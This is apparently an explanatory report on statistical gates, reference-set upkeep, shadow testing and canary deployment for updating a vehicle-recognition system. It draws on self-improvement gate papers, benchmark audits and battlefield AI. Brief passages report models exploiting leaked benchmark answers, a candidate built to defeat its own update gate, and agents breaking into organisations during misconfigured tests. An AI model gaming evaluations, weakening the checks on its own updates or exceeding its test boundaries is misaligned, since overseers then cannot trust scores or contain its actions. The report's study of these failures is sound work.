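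In their simulations, Feng and colleagues tested candidates on newly collected cases rather than a frozen set. This avoids the problem of adaptive reuse but needs a steady supply of labels. In three of the five tests, each step brought between 200 and 650 new cases. At a minute per photograph, that would take the checkpoint curators between three and eleven hours a week.

The error-controlled policies also delayed improvements. When candidates came from retraining on a growing supply of data, all the updating policies ended with a sensitivity of about 0.95, but the error-controlled policies averaged 0.825 over the whole run, compared with 0.922 for approving every candidate. They also fell behind when every candidate was four points better than the version in use.

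In the last test, each model's performance rose and fell over time, and every candidate was worse than the approved version on average. When the ranking of the models stayed the same, the error-controlled policy approved almost nothing and did no harm. When the ranking changed, so that a candidate was sometimes better than the approved version, the policy sometimes approved it at the wrong moment. The policy finished at 0.63, compared with 0.77 for never updating. This gap partly reflects where in the cycle the simulation stopped, since the averages over the whole run were much closer, at 0.69 for the policy and 0.71 for never updating. A checkpoint system could have the same problem if the gate approved a model in January because it handled snow well, and the force still used it in July.

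Feng and colleagues therefore recommend checking that rankings are fairly stable before relying on such a gate. They also concede that their policies cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up a good deal of improvement. They suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years, with the automatic gate approving updates in between.

### A budget for mistakes

A gate that wrongly passes a bad candidate 5% of the time may be safe enough for one update. But if it faced 52 bad candidates in a year, each with new test data, it would pass at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. An error budget, like the one in the 2022 study of medical software, instead divides a single acceptable chance of a mistake, δ, among all the tests. If nobody knows how many tests there will be, the shares can shrink so that they never add up to more than δ. One such schedule gives test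 number k the share

α_k = δ/(k(k + 1)).

With δ = 0.05, the first test may err with probability 0.025, the second with 0.0083 and the tenth with 0.00045.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to systems that modify themselves. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are very hard to find for systems that learn from noisy data, so the statistical version accepts a test result instead. It freezes the candidate, reserves the next share of the budget and only then draws the test cases. It installs the candidate if the test shows that it improves on the current version at the error level set by that share, and deducts the share whether or not the candidate passes.

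The guarantee follows from the union bound. If every test keeps to its own error level, given everything that happened before it, then

Pr[the gate ever accepts a change that is not an improvement] ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ.

Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system's true performance never falls. This rules out creep, because the gate no longer allows small losses.

The result depends on several assumptions. The measure of performance and the kind of case it covers must stay the same throughout the series. Snow or a new fleet of police cars would break this assumption, and Wu and colleagues say that dividing time into periods with separate budgets does not by itself solve the problem. The test cases must be new draws, made after the candidate is final. They can be drawn at random from one fixed pool, but the guarantee then covers only performance on that pool. The system must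 install exactly the version that passed, and no candidate may alter the test, its data or the record of the budget.

Their experiments give only modest support for budgeting across the whole series. In one, a program chose settings for numerical integration in 2,000 sequences of 40 rounds. A quick check on eight examples accepted at least one non-improving change in 76.5% of the sequences. The budgeted gate accepted none and ended with slightly better settings, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations as the quick check. An ordinary 5% test for each candidate, with no overall budget, also accepted none and needed slightly fewer evaluations than the budgeted gate.

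In a second set of simulations, the budget cut the share of sequences with a mistake from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were cases of accepting changes that made no difference, and with the budget the gate also accepted fewer real improvements. Only one trained model, an image classifier, went through the full procedure, and the gate accepted one of its two proposed updates. The work is a preprint, and its current version no longer counts several earlier training runs as certified improvements.

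The main drawback of a budget is that later tests become harder to pass. Wu and colleagues calculated how often a candidate would pass if it wins 55% of head-to-head comparisons with the incumbent and each test allows up to 512 comparisons. It passes a single 5% test 29% of the time. Under the shrinking budget, it passes 4.6% of the time as the tenth candidate and 1% of the time as the fortieth. A better test could raise these rates, but no test limited to 512 comparisons could pass the fortieth candidate more than 4% of the time.

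The same calculation applies to the checkpoints. Suppose a candidate is one point better than the incumbent, the two disagree on 3% of photographs, and the curators verify 2,000 new photographs for each test. The candidate would pass about 73% of the time in the first week, 6% at the end of the first year and 2% at the end of the third. If the engineers planned for exactly three years and divided the budget equally among the 156 tests, its chance of passing would be about 20% every week.

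More labels would solve the problem. To keep the chance of passing at 80%, the curators would need about 2,400 photographs for the first test, 7,400 for the 52nd and 8,900 for the 156th. The number grows slowly after the first year, but checking 8,900 photographs in a week would take about 150 hours, roughly the work of four full-time people.

### Do gates have limits that no design can remove?

Three recent papers try to prove that the trade-off between safety and improvement is unavoidable for broad classes of gate. These theorems apply to the checkpoints only if their assumptions fit a system that updates weekly for three years, or 156 times in all.

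Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies gates that judge each change from measurable features, when safe and unsafe changes overlap on those features. The theory has a fixed risk budget B, which is the sum over all steps of the probability of accepting an unsafe change. The main practical result is a ceiling on how many safe changes such a gate can be expected to accept in N steps, even if every change on offer is safe:

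N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ).

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Δ is the distance between the average safe and the average unsafe change, in standard deviations. Suppose there are 100 steps, with B = 1 and Δ = 1. Each step may let through 1% of unsafe changes, so the gate's threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the average unsafe change. The average safe change is 1.33 standard deviations below that threshold, so only about 9% of safe changes pass, which gives at most 9 acceptances in 100 steps. The maximum rises to 18 in 1,000 steps and to 87 in a million.

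Scrivens contrasts those 87 acceptances with about 500,000 for a gate based on proof. That gate starts from a version known to be safe, calculates how far the model's numbers can move before its behaviour could become unsafe, and accepts any change smaller than that distance. The 500,000 figure assumes that half of all safe changes pass. In a test on the language model GPT-2, the estimated share was 35%, and the safe distance depended on an estimate instead of a proof. All the accepted versions also stay close to the same starting point, unless someone verifies a new one. For the checkpoints, a proof could cover only a list of photographs whose answers people already know, because no one has a formula for what an armoured vehicle looks like.

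For 156 updates with B = 1 and Δ = 1, the formula gives a ceiling of about 11 accepted changes. Scrivens reports smaller separations in three physical systems, between 0.06 and 0.09, which lower the ceiling to little more than one. The theorem assumes a fixed separation, but the checkpoint curators can increase it by testing on more photographs. If good candidates are one point better than the incumbent, bad ones are one point worse, and the standard error is 0.39 points, as before, then the two groups are more than five standard errors apart, and the gate could accept over 99% of the good ones.

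The limit is severe when the evidence for each decision is weak and cannot grow, but much less severe when the gate can gather more labels. Scrivens also says that a gate of this kind may be good enough for about 100 steps if the risk budget is generous. The work is a single-author preprint and assumes continuous changes to a model's numbers. Under a separate theorem, total acceptances stay finite even over an endless series if the permitted risk shrinks quickly enough, as it does under the schedule α_k above. The theorem does not cover some slower schedules.

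Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for their own kind of gate. The gate eventually stops accepting changes if every test has a fixed maximum number of win-or-lose comparisons and the error shares have a finite sum. For tests of 512 comparisons, however, the theorem's upper limit on the expected number of acceptances is 0.05 × 2^512, which is far too high to be useful for three years of weekly updates.

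Another limit applies to how complex a system may become. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, measure complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. A family with a very large VC dimension can fit almost any set of answers, including wrong ones, so a good fit is weak evidence that a model will do well on new cases. They apply this measure to the family of all models that a system could reach under its own rules for changing itself. Their theorem states that the system can learn reliably from a finite sample, whatever the source of the data, if and only if this family has a finite VC dimension.

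A checkpoint system that retrains the same network design every week meets this condition automatically. It could violate the condition only if it were free to keep enlarging its network without limit. The paper assumes that examples are independent and come from a source that never changes. It is marked as reviewed on the open peer review platform OpenReview.

The gate that Wang and colleagues recommend is harder to use. It accepts a model only if it comes from a family chosen in advance, with VC dimension at most K, and beats the incumbent on the validation set by at least 2ε + τ. The margin ε allows for sampling error in each of the two scores, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having. Since the margin covers every model in the family at once, the engineers can reuse the validation set as often as they like. This requires a large ε, roughly √((K + ln(1/δ))/n) for n examples.

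Even with K = 20, 2,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, ε is about 11 points if we ignore a constant factor. A candidate would have to score more than 21 points above the incumbent, which is impossible when the incumbent is already right 90% of the time. Image networks have millions of adjustable numbers and usually much larger VC dimensions, so the guarantee is useless for them at any realistic number of photographs.

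This gate also limits how many updates can pass, because each one must reduce the true error rate by at least τ. If τ is half a percentage point, a system that starts with a 10% error rate and can never get below 4% can accept at most 12 updates. For a fixed task, stopping there does no harm because little is left to gain. If the traffic changes, the assumption of a fixed source fails and the limit no longer applies. Like the error-budget guarantee, this one holds only if the system cannot weaken its own gate.

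The most general claim comes from *The Self-Improvement Problem*, an October 2026 preprint by Moser, Frolov and colleagues. They prove that no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else if candidates may be arbitrary programs with no limit on running time. The proof starts with an incumbent that fails at some task and builds a candidate that runs the gate on itself. The candidate is designed to fail at the task if the gate accepts it and succeed if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. Adding randomness does not help, and hiding the gate only makes such a candidate harder to build.

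Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result about what programs can determine about other programs. They also provide versions of their three main theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. The impossibility result matters most for agents that write and run code. An image classifier, by contrast, does a fixed amount of calculation on each photograph and cannot run the gate. If tests have a time limit and the number of candidates is finite, a gate can test every candidate and pick out any that improve the measured score. The theorem also does not cover a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not fully automatic.

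Their last result also applies to ordinary systems. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, and the current system can solve all of them but exceeds the time limit on each, so it scores zero. The first update makes the system fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. The score rises from zero to one, while the number of tasks the system can solve falls from ten to nine. After five such updates, it scores five and can solve only five tasks. Each update raised the benchmark score, so neither an error budget nor a comparison with every earlier version would have stopped the decline.

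Moser and colleagues suggest occasional tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss in this example. At the checkpoints, a loss could go unnoticed in anything the photographs leave out. If the curators took all 2,000 in daylight, the system's score on them could rise every week while its performance at night got steadily worse.

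## What if the reference set is wrong or out of date?

A gate can also make mistakes on cases its reference set covers. The curators may have recorded wrong answers, or their answers may have gone out of date as the traffic changed.

The best evidence on wrong answers comes from benchmarks, the public reference sets that AI companies use to compare their models. In 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to clean up the benchmark SWE-bench. Each problem in it is a real bug report from an open-source project, and a program grades the model's repair by running tests that the model cannot see. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

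OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many of the 500 problems were still faulty. One test requires a function name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a model that fixes the bug but names the function differently fails. Another test checks for fixes to three bugs when the description mentions only one. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had serious flaws like these.

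That figure covers only the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty tests make good models fail, so this sample contains a disproportionate number of them. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, which means at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. Nobody audited the other 362.

Three reviewers per problem should have caught more flaws. If each reviewer independently missed one flaw in five, and one objection was enough to exclude a problem, all three would miss 0.8% of flaws, or about 14 problems even if all 1,699 were flawed. But 82 flawed problems got through, which suggests that the reviewers overlooked the same flaws or were more lenient than the later auditors. For example, a test that requires a name the problem doesn't state looks reasonable until someone writes a correct repair and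 sees it fail.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. Five engineers examined each of these and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the full set. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken, or 27.4%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, which would be too low if the filter missed many broken tasks. In the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a programmer who went through the entire set reports that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable, a narrower category than broken.

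Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too weak, so an incomplete repair could pass. The best models passed 80.3% of all tasks. If 30% were broken, only 70% were sound, so the best models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. They may have passed them because of weak tests, good guesses or copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

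FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted, had a similar error rate. Its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the whole benchmark. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted check had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records that, after a human review, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Together, these made up 42% of the original 350.

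A lorry is much easier to label than a research problem in mathematics, so the checkpoint curators should make far fewer mistakes. An error rate of 3% would be respectable, but it can still make the gate's result wrong if the models are good.

### How 3% of wrong labels can reject the better model

Suppose 60 of the 2,000 photographs show armoured cash vans that the curators recorded as delivery vans. The incumbent was trained on a vehicle register with the same mistake and labels half of these vans as delivery vans. The candidate was trained on a corrected register and identifies all 60 correctly.

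| | Candidate | Incumbent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real mistakes on the 1,940 correctly labelled photographs | 20 | 30 |
| Real mistakes on the 60 wrongly labelled photographs | 0 | 30 |
| True accuracy | 99% | 97% |
| Score at the gate | 96% | 97% |

The candidate makes a third as many mistakes as the incumbent and also does better on the correctly labelled photographs. But it scores 20 photographs lower, because the gate marks it wrong on all 60 cash vans and counts 30 of the incumbent's errors as correct. A gate that allows a drop of at most ten photographs rejects it.

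Let a be the candidate's lead on the correctly labelled photographs, and k the number of wrong labels that the incumbent repeats while the candidate gives the right answer. If the candidate repeats none of the wrong labels, then

true lead = a + k, and measured lead = a − k.

In the example, the better model leads by 10 on the correctly labelled photographs and by 30 on the wrongly labelled ones, so its true lead of 40 is measured as a deficit of 20. The gate ranks the two models in the wrong order whenever the better model's lead on the wrongly labelled photographs is larger than its lead on the correctly labelled ones. With 60 wrong labels, the lead on those photographs cannot exceed 60, so a candidate that leads by more than 60 on the correctly labelled ones would still come out ahead. Leads that large are common early in a system's life but rare once it is right 97% of the time.

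Scattered mistakes do less harm. If the 60 wrong labels had nothing in common, both models would lose about three points and the better one would usually still score higher. Errors that follow a pattern are dangerous because a model can learn the same pattern, and collecting more photographs does not help. With 20,000 photographs and the same mistake about cash vans, the gate would still reject the better model, with greater statistical confidence.

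The curators could find this error by rechecking the photographs on which the two versions disagree. There are at most 80 of these, including 30 of the cash vans, and rechecking them would take a little over an hour. Rechecking only the incumbent's apparent failures would be less useful. It would uncover the other 30 cash vans, but correcting those labels would add 30 to both scores and leave the candidate 20 behind.

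Neither check shows how many labels are wrong in the whole set, because neither uses a random sample. For the same reason, 59.4% was not the rate for SWE-bench Verified. If the curators recheck 200 photographs chosen at random and find six wrong labels, the rate for the whole set is probably between 1% and 6%. The recheck also has to be independent of the original labelling, since a curator who sees the recorded answer may simply agree with it.

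### When correct answers stop being useful

Suppose now that every label is correct, but the vehicles on the road begin to change. A delivery company repaints its fleet, and some drivers who would rather not be stopped alter their markings. The incumbent is right on only 40% of these new-looking vehicles and still right on 90% of the others. If s is their share of traffic, its accuracy on the road is

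0.9(1 − s) + 0.4s = 0.9 − 0.5s.

Its score on the frozen photographs stays at 90% whatever s is.

The training program then produces a candidate that has learned from recent traffic. The candidate is right on 80% of the new-looking vehicles and 88.5% of the older kinds. The gate rejects it because 88.5% is below 90%.

| New-looking vehicles in traffic | Incumbent, frozen score | Incumbent, on the road | Rejected candidate, on the road |
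| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 90% | 90% | 88.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 85% | 87.7% |
| 20% | 90% | 80% | 86.8% |
| 30% | 90% | 75% | 86.0% |

Once the new-looking vehicles exceed about 4% of traffic, the gate blocks an improvement. An outdated reference set can therefore keep a declining version in service as well as hide its decline.

A set also goes out of date when its answers leak into the training data. OpenAI had its model GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for up to 15 rounds per problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original programmer's fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it drew on the project's release notes to identify an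 option that the tests required but the task description did not. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark rather than skill.

The checkpoint system could have the same problem without anyone copying a file. Local lorries pass the same cameras every day, so Monday's photograph of a lorry may be in the reference set and Tuesday's in the training data. The system would then score well on lorries that were also in its training data.

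Benchmarks for coding models have aged within months. OpenAI reports that the leading models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that was real progress, but a test becomes useful for different comparisons once most models pass it. As models solve more of the sound tasks, broken tasks make up a growing share of the remaining failures.

### How fast do battlefield models age?

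In war, the other side has a reason to make recognition models fail. In 2026, Russian forces began painting zebra stripes on vehicles to confuse Ukraine's AI-guided drones. In UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), the lab's Todd Humphreys explains that the painted vehicles no longer look like the classifier's training images. He told the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that a person can easily see through the disguise, but that the classifier would need retraining on thousands of images. The Russians could then change the paint, and the classifier would need retraining again. Photographs had already shown a truck painted with swirls instead of stripes.

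This is an expert's judgement about a classifier, not a test of one, but Ukrainian developers describe a similar cycle. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. Russia and Ukraine both use decoys such as inflatable tanks, and Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their recognition models on new footage to keep up. They prefer small models trained on small datasets, partly because these are quick to retrain. The paper does not give the time between updates.

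Keeping a reference set up to date is probably never finished, given how much new data arrives. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* reports that Ukraine's front-line drones and other unmanned systems produce more than 50,000 video streams a month, and that developers receive new training data every day. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* describes a training platform with 5 million annotated battlefield frames, which the ministry keeps adding to. Both examples are mainly training data, not a reference set.

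The ministry also states that its Avengers system detects 70% of the enemy equipment shown in video streams. To measure this, people must have watched footage that the system had not marked and counted the equipment it missed. UNITED24 Media notes that the ministry announced the same figure in 2025. Performance may have held steady while the targets changed, or the ministry may still be quoting the old measurement. Readers cannot tell which without the date of the measurement and a description of the footage.

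Humphreys's estimate of thousands of images is for retraining, and testing takes fewer. Measuring accuracy on one new paint scheme to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes no more than 400 verified images, whatever the true accuracy is. Verifying them at a minute each would take less than seven hours. Noticing the new paint scheme is harder, and the frozen set doesn't help with that.

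### A random sample of live work

The simplest way to notice a change is to have people verify a random sample of recent cases. Suppose the checkpoints photograph 10,000 vehicles a week and the curators check 200 photographs at random. If the system is right 90% of the time, they should find about 180 correct answers, and their estimate of its accuracy would have a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. An alarm set to go off at 172 or fewer correct answers would do so in about 4% of weeks when nothing had changed. If accuracy fell by five points, the alarm would go off in about two weeks out of three, so it would probably catch the fall within two or three weeks.

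This precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the force. Two hundred photographs drawn at random from a million vehicles are as informative as 200 drawn from 10,000, which helps a small team. The advantage shrinks if the curators want a separate figure for each kind of work. Five kinds of target, by day and by night, in clear and bad weather, and through ordinary and thermal cameras, make 40 combinations. Checking 200 images for each would mean checking 8,000 images, which takes about 133 hours. The sample also has to come from many videos, because successive frames from one video are nearly identical.

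Having the system choose which cases people check would save this labour but give a misleading measure of accuracy. Many systems report how confident they are in each answer and send the doubtful ones to a person, which is a good way to find useful training examples. But suppose that 1,000 of the week's 10,000 photographs are doubtful, and that the system is right on 54% of those and 94% of the other 9,000. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but people who check only the doubtful photographs will measure 54%.

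They could allow for that if the relation between the two figures stayed the same. But now 500 vehicles from the confident pile appear in new paint, and the system misclassifies all of them with full confidence. Overall accuracy drops to about 85%. The doubtful pile has not changed, so the people checking it still find 54%.

Records of actual stops have a similar bias. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 vehicles are armoured, and the system stops 120 vehicles, 60 of them armoured, so half the stops are correct. Some of the drivers then change their markings, and the following month the system stops only 60 vehicles a week, 30 of them armoured. Half the stops are still correct, so the record looks the same, but the system now catches only 30% of the armoured vehicles, down from 60%.

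The missing cases are among the 9,940 vehicles that the system did not stop, and finding them takes a lot of work. Only 70 of these vehicles are armoured, so a random sample of 200 would contain one or two, and the curators would have to look at about 1,400 photographs to find ten. The curators can at least identify armoured vehicles from photographs, but to check for weapons, somebody would have to stop and search vehicles that the system had cleared.

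Curators can still concentrate on difficult cases if they control the odds of selection. They might draw one in ten of the doubtful photographs and one in 90 of the others, to get 100 of each. To calculate overall accuracy, they then count each doubtful photograph ten times and each of the others 90 times. The standard error is 2.2 points, almost the same as for a simple random sample, and the curators see five times as many doubtful photographs. The method works only if every photograph has some chance of selection, including those the system classifies with high confidence.

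### Replacing part of the set

Once people have verified a weekly sample, they can use it to test later candidates. The curators might permanently keep 1,000 of their original photographs and add the last five weekly samples of 200, for another 1,000. Each week, the newest sample replaces the oldest. Every sample is dated, so anyone reading a score knows which period it covers.

A lower score on the core means that the system has become worse at something it used to do, while a gap between the core and the fresh layer suggests that the traffic has changed. When new-looking vehicles reach 10% of traffic, the candidate from the table above scores 88.5% on the core, compared with the incumbent's 90%, and about 87.7% on the fresh layer, compared with 85%. A person must then decide whether a gain of nearly three points on present traffic is worth a loss of one and a half on the old. If snow or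 harvest traffic will return, as in the simulation where the ranking of models kept changing, the old skills may be worth keeping.

Photographs whose correct answer may change do not belong in a permanent core. Examples include photographs of police cars that the public may one day drive. Photographs of buses are a better choice because the correct answer stays the same. But a core that contains only stable cases leaves out much of what goes wrong in practice, so part of the test has to come from the fresh layer.

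Changing the set also means that new scores are not directly comparable with old ones, but curators can link them by running the same versions on both sets. Suppose the version in use scores 90% on 2,000 old photographs and 87% on 2,000 new ones. The new set seems to be three points harder, with a standard error of about one point. Error accumulates each time curators replace the set and link the scores again.

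A conversion between old and new scores that is based on one version may also fail for another. A candidate trained on recent traffic might score 88.5% on the old photographs and 88% on the new ones. Adding three points to its new score would give 91% on the old scale, which is two and a half points too high. It is safer to keep earlier versions in working order and run them on the new photographs, so that the curators can compare last year's version with this year's on the same test without converting scores.

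Epoch AI did much the same with FrontierMath. It kept the first version of the benchmark available and reran a selection of notable models on the corrected one. Scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a page that collects Epoch's posts. In its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch said the new version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability. Anyone who compared an old model's score on the first version with a new model's score on the second would mistake some of the effect of the corrections for progress.

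Removing photographs can also inflate a score. The incumbent gets 200 of the 2,000 wrong. If the curators look through those 200 and discard 40 as too blurred to judge, the score rises from 90% to 1,800/1,960, or 91.8%, even though the system has not changed. Some of the 1,800 photographs it got right were probably blurred too, but the curators didn't check those. Curators can avoid this bias by setting the criteria for removal in advance and applying them to the whole set, or by retiring photographs by age.

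### What each refresh risks

Each new batch makes the test more relevant but can also introduce new errors. OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, where an audit found that at least 16% of the problems were flawed, and recommended another benchmark. After a second audit, it now believes about 30% of that benchmark is broken. The audits used different methods, so the figures do not prove that the second benchmark was worse, but switching clearly did not remove the problem. OpenAI attributes many of the flaws to how the tasks originated. Programmers had written the bug reports and tests for each other during long discussions, and never intended them as self-contained exam questions. Vehicle registers are also kept for another purpose, so labels copied from them would include any errors that are acceptable for that purpose.

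New labels are also risky because curators have had only days to find mistakes in them, compared with years for the old ones. Curators can reduce the risk by having two people label each new photograph independently, and by recording scores on a new batch for a few weeks before those scores count at the gate. Using two labellers doubles the labour, and the trial period keeps outdated photographs in use at the gate for longer. Neither precaution would stop an insider from deliberately changing the standard.

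The checkpoints take little work in a quiet week. Two people can label 200 photographs each in less than seven hours in total, and reviewing disagreements between versions adds an hour or two. A new disguise takes far more work if the register no longer provides usable labels. With 400 images for testing and 3,000 for retraining (a guess at what "thousands" means), two independent labels per image take about 113 hours. Five full-time curators could handle one such change a week, but not two.

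They might not be able to collect the images that quickly. If the disguised vehicles make up 10% of traffic, about 1,000 pass the cameras each week, and collecting 3,400 photographs would take between three and four weeks. At 1% of traffic it would take 34 weeks, and the drivers would have plenty of time to repaint their vehicles.

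## What do shadow testing and canary deployment catch that the reference set misses?

A reference set contains only what its curators collected before the candidate existed, and even a fresh layer is some days behind current conditions on the road. It also tests the model alone, but at a checkpoint the model depends on cameras, networks and other software that can fail. Shadow testing and canary deployment try the candidate on live work, under current conditions and with the systems it depends on, but nobody knows the right answers in advance.

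### Shadow testing step by step

In a shadow test, software copies each live photograph to both the current version and the new one and logs both answers, but only the current version's answer takes effect. Google calls this "teeing" and suggests comparing the two sets of responses. At the end of the week, a program lists the photographs on which the answers differ.

Suppose the versions disagree on 400 of the week's 10,000 photographs. The curators draw 100 of these at random and identify each vehicle without seeing which version gave which answer. They find that the incumbent was right on 65, the candidate on 25 and neither on 10. At that rate, the incumbent would be right on about 160 more photographs than the candidate across all 400 disagreements, or 1.6 percentage points of the week's traffic. The standard error is about 0.34 points, so the candidate is almost certainly worse on present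 traffic, regardless of its score at the gate. The review takes less than two hours. A random sample of 100 photographs from the whole week would have included only about four disagreements.

The log also shows where the versions differ. If 300 of the 400 disagreements come from one checkpoint after dark, the curators know where to start looking. But they can't use the log to find vehicles that both versions get wrong in the same way, and such errors are likely if both versions learned from the same faulty register. The curators still need their weekly random sample to find those.

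### What a shadow test cannot show

If the candidate would have stopped a van that the incumbent let through, the van drives on and nobody learns whether it was carrying weapons. The log also doesn't show how the candidate's decisions would have changed traffic. A candidate that stopped twice as many lorries would cause queues, and some drivers would switch to other roads. The problem is worse for a system that steers. If a drone's candidate software would have turned left where the incumbent turned right, every later image in the log comes from the incumbent's route instead of the one the candidate would have taken.

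A shadow test also assumes that the candidate cannot affect anything outside the test. Google warns that this can fail in systems that store information from one request to the next. If both versions share a cache of recent results, each can fill it for the other, which makes the candidate look faster than it is. At the checkpoints, the danger would be a shared watch list. If the candidate could add number plates to it, the incumbent would stop those vehicles, and the test would put people in front of armed police. Isolation is harder still for AI agents that can run commands and use networks. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured tests.

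### How a canary deployment works

A canary's answers take effect, so engineers can see some of the consequences. To judge those consequences, they need a control group that differs from the canary only in its software.

Comparing a canary with the previous week's service is unreliable because usage changes from day to day. Google gives the example of a system released on a Monday, whose first working day would be compared with a weekend. The rest of the current service is a better control, but machines that have been running for weeks behave differently from ones that have just started. Kayenta, an automated canary judge from Google and Netflix, avoids this difference by adding a third group. Kaul and Phillips explain in *Introducing Kayenta* that it might send 1% of traffic to the canary and compare it with a newly started copy of the old version, called the baseline. Kayenta works with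 the release software Spinnaker, whose guide *Best practices for configuring canary* says the baseline should have the same size, starting time and type of traffic as the canary.

For the checkpoints, this means choosing vehicles for the canary at random at every site. If the canary were a single checkpoint beside a harbour, engineers could not tell whether poor results came from the candidate or from a difficult road. Even with random selection, the canary can affect the control group. A driver stopped by the canary in the morning may take another road in the afternoon or have a new police record, and either could change the control group's inputs.

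Engineers next choose the metrics for comparing the two groups. Google recommends no more than about a dozen, because each needs its own definition of acceptable behaviour, and too many false alarms lead operators to ignore the canary. The measurement period also has to fit within the canary's run. If a canary runs for 30 minutes, a metric that counts errors per hour will include errors from before the canary began.

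Engineers then expand the canary in stages. In the smallest stage, they look for crashes and failed requests, which they can detect with little traffic. They check subtler metrics later, when there is more data. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, moves an update through a test stage, a canary and a pilot before releasing it to lightly used regions, busier regions and finally the rest.

### How Kayenta decides

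Kayenta collects the chosen metrics from the canary and the baseline and compares each one separately between the two. According to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*, the default judge uses the Mann-Whitney test. This test checks whether values from one group tend to be higher than those from the other, without assuming that they follow a bell curve. The judge flags a metric only if the test finds a difference at 98% confidence and the difference exceeds a size the engineers have set.

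The score for each group of metrics is the percentage that passed, and the total is a weighted average of these scores, from 0 to 100. A high total promotes the candidate, a low one triggers rollback, and one in between can go to a person for approval. A large enough failure on any single metric that engineers have marked as critical sets the total to zero. An operations engineer at the navigation company Waze, which has over 1,000 release pipelines, told Kaul and Phillips that any human step in canary analysis could badly delay releases.

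This judge passes a candidate unless there is evidence that it is worse, whereas a non-inferiority test requires evidence that it is not worse by more than a set margin. In one of Spinnaker's examples, response times rise by 23% when the engineers allowed only 20%, but the canary still passes because the measurements are too noisy to establish a difference. Almost any candidate can therefore pass if the canary is short or small.

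### How many decisions does a 1% canary need?

Suppose the incumbent is wrong on 10% of vehicles and the candidate on 12%. The engineers want a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise. For error rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = 6.18 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

decisions, where 6.18 comes from the two chosen probabilities. Here that is 6.18 × (0.09 + 0.1056)/0.0004, or about 3,000 decisions by the canary and 3,000 by the baseline. People must also verify all 6,000, which takes about 100 hours at a minute each.

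The checkpoints photograph 10,000 vehicles a week, so a 1% canary handles 100 of them and would need 30 weeks. If the engineers stopped after one week, they would detect the rise only about 12% of the time. The table shows how the answer changes with the size of the fault and the size of the force.

| Candidate's error rate (incumbent's is 10%) | Decisions needed in each group | Time for a 1% canary, 10,000 vehicles a week | Time for a 1% canary, a million vehicles a week |
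| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | about 50 | half a week | under an hour |
| 15% | about 540 | 5 weeks | 9 hours |
| 12% | about 3,000 | 30 weeks | 2 days |
| 10.5% | about 45,500 | almost 9 years | 4 to 5 weeks |

A canary is good at catching severe faults but not small ones. It can detect the half-point losses that add up to creep only in a very large system, and even there someone would have to verify 91,000 decisions.

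Google's simple model of canary risk assumes that detection takes about as long with a canary as without one. That assumption is reasonable when 20% of requests fail, but not for a small rise in errors. With the 12% candidate, about 60 extra errors occur in the 3,000 canary decisions needed to detect the change, whether those decisions take a day or half a year. A canary's small share of traffic limits the damage mainly when labels arrive late. If verification takes a week, the candidate makes 200 extra errors in the meantime in full use, but only two in a 1% canary.

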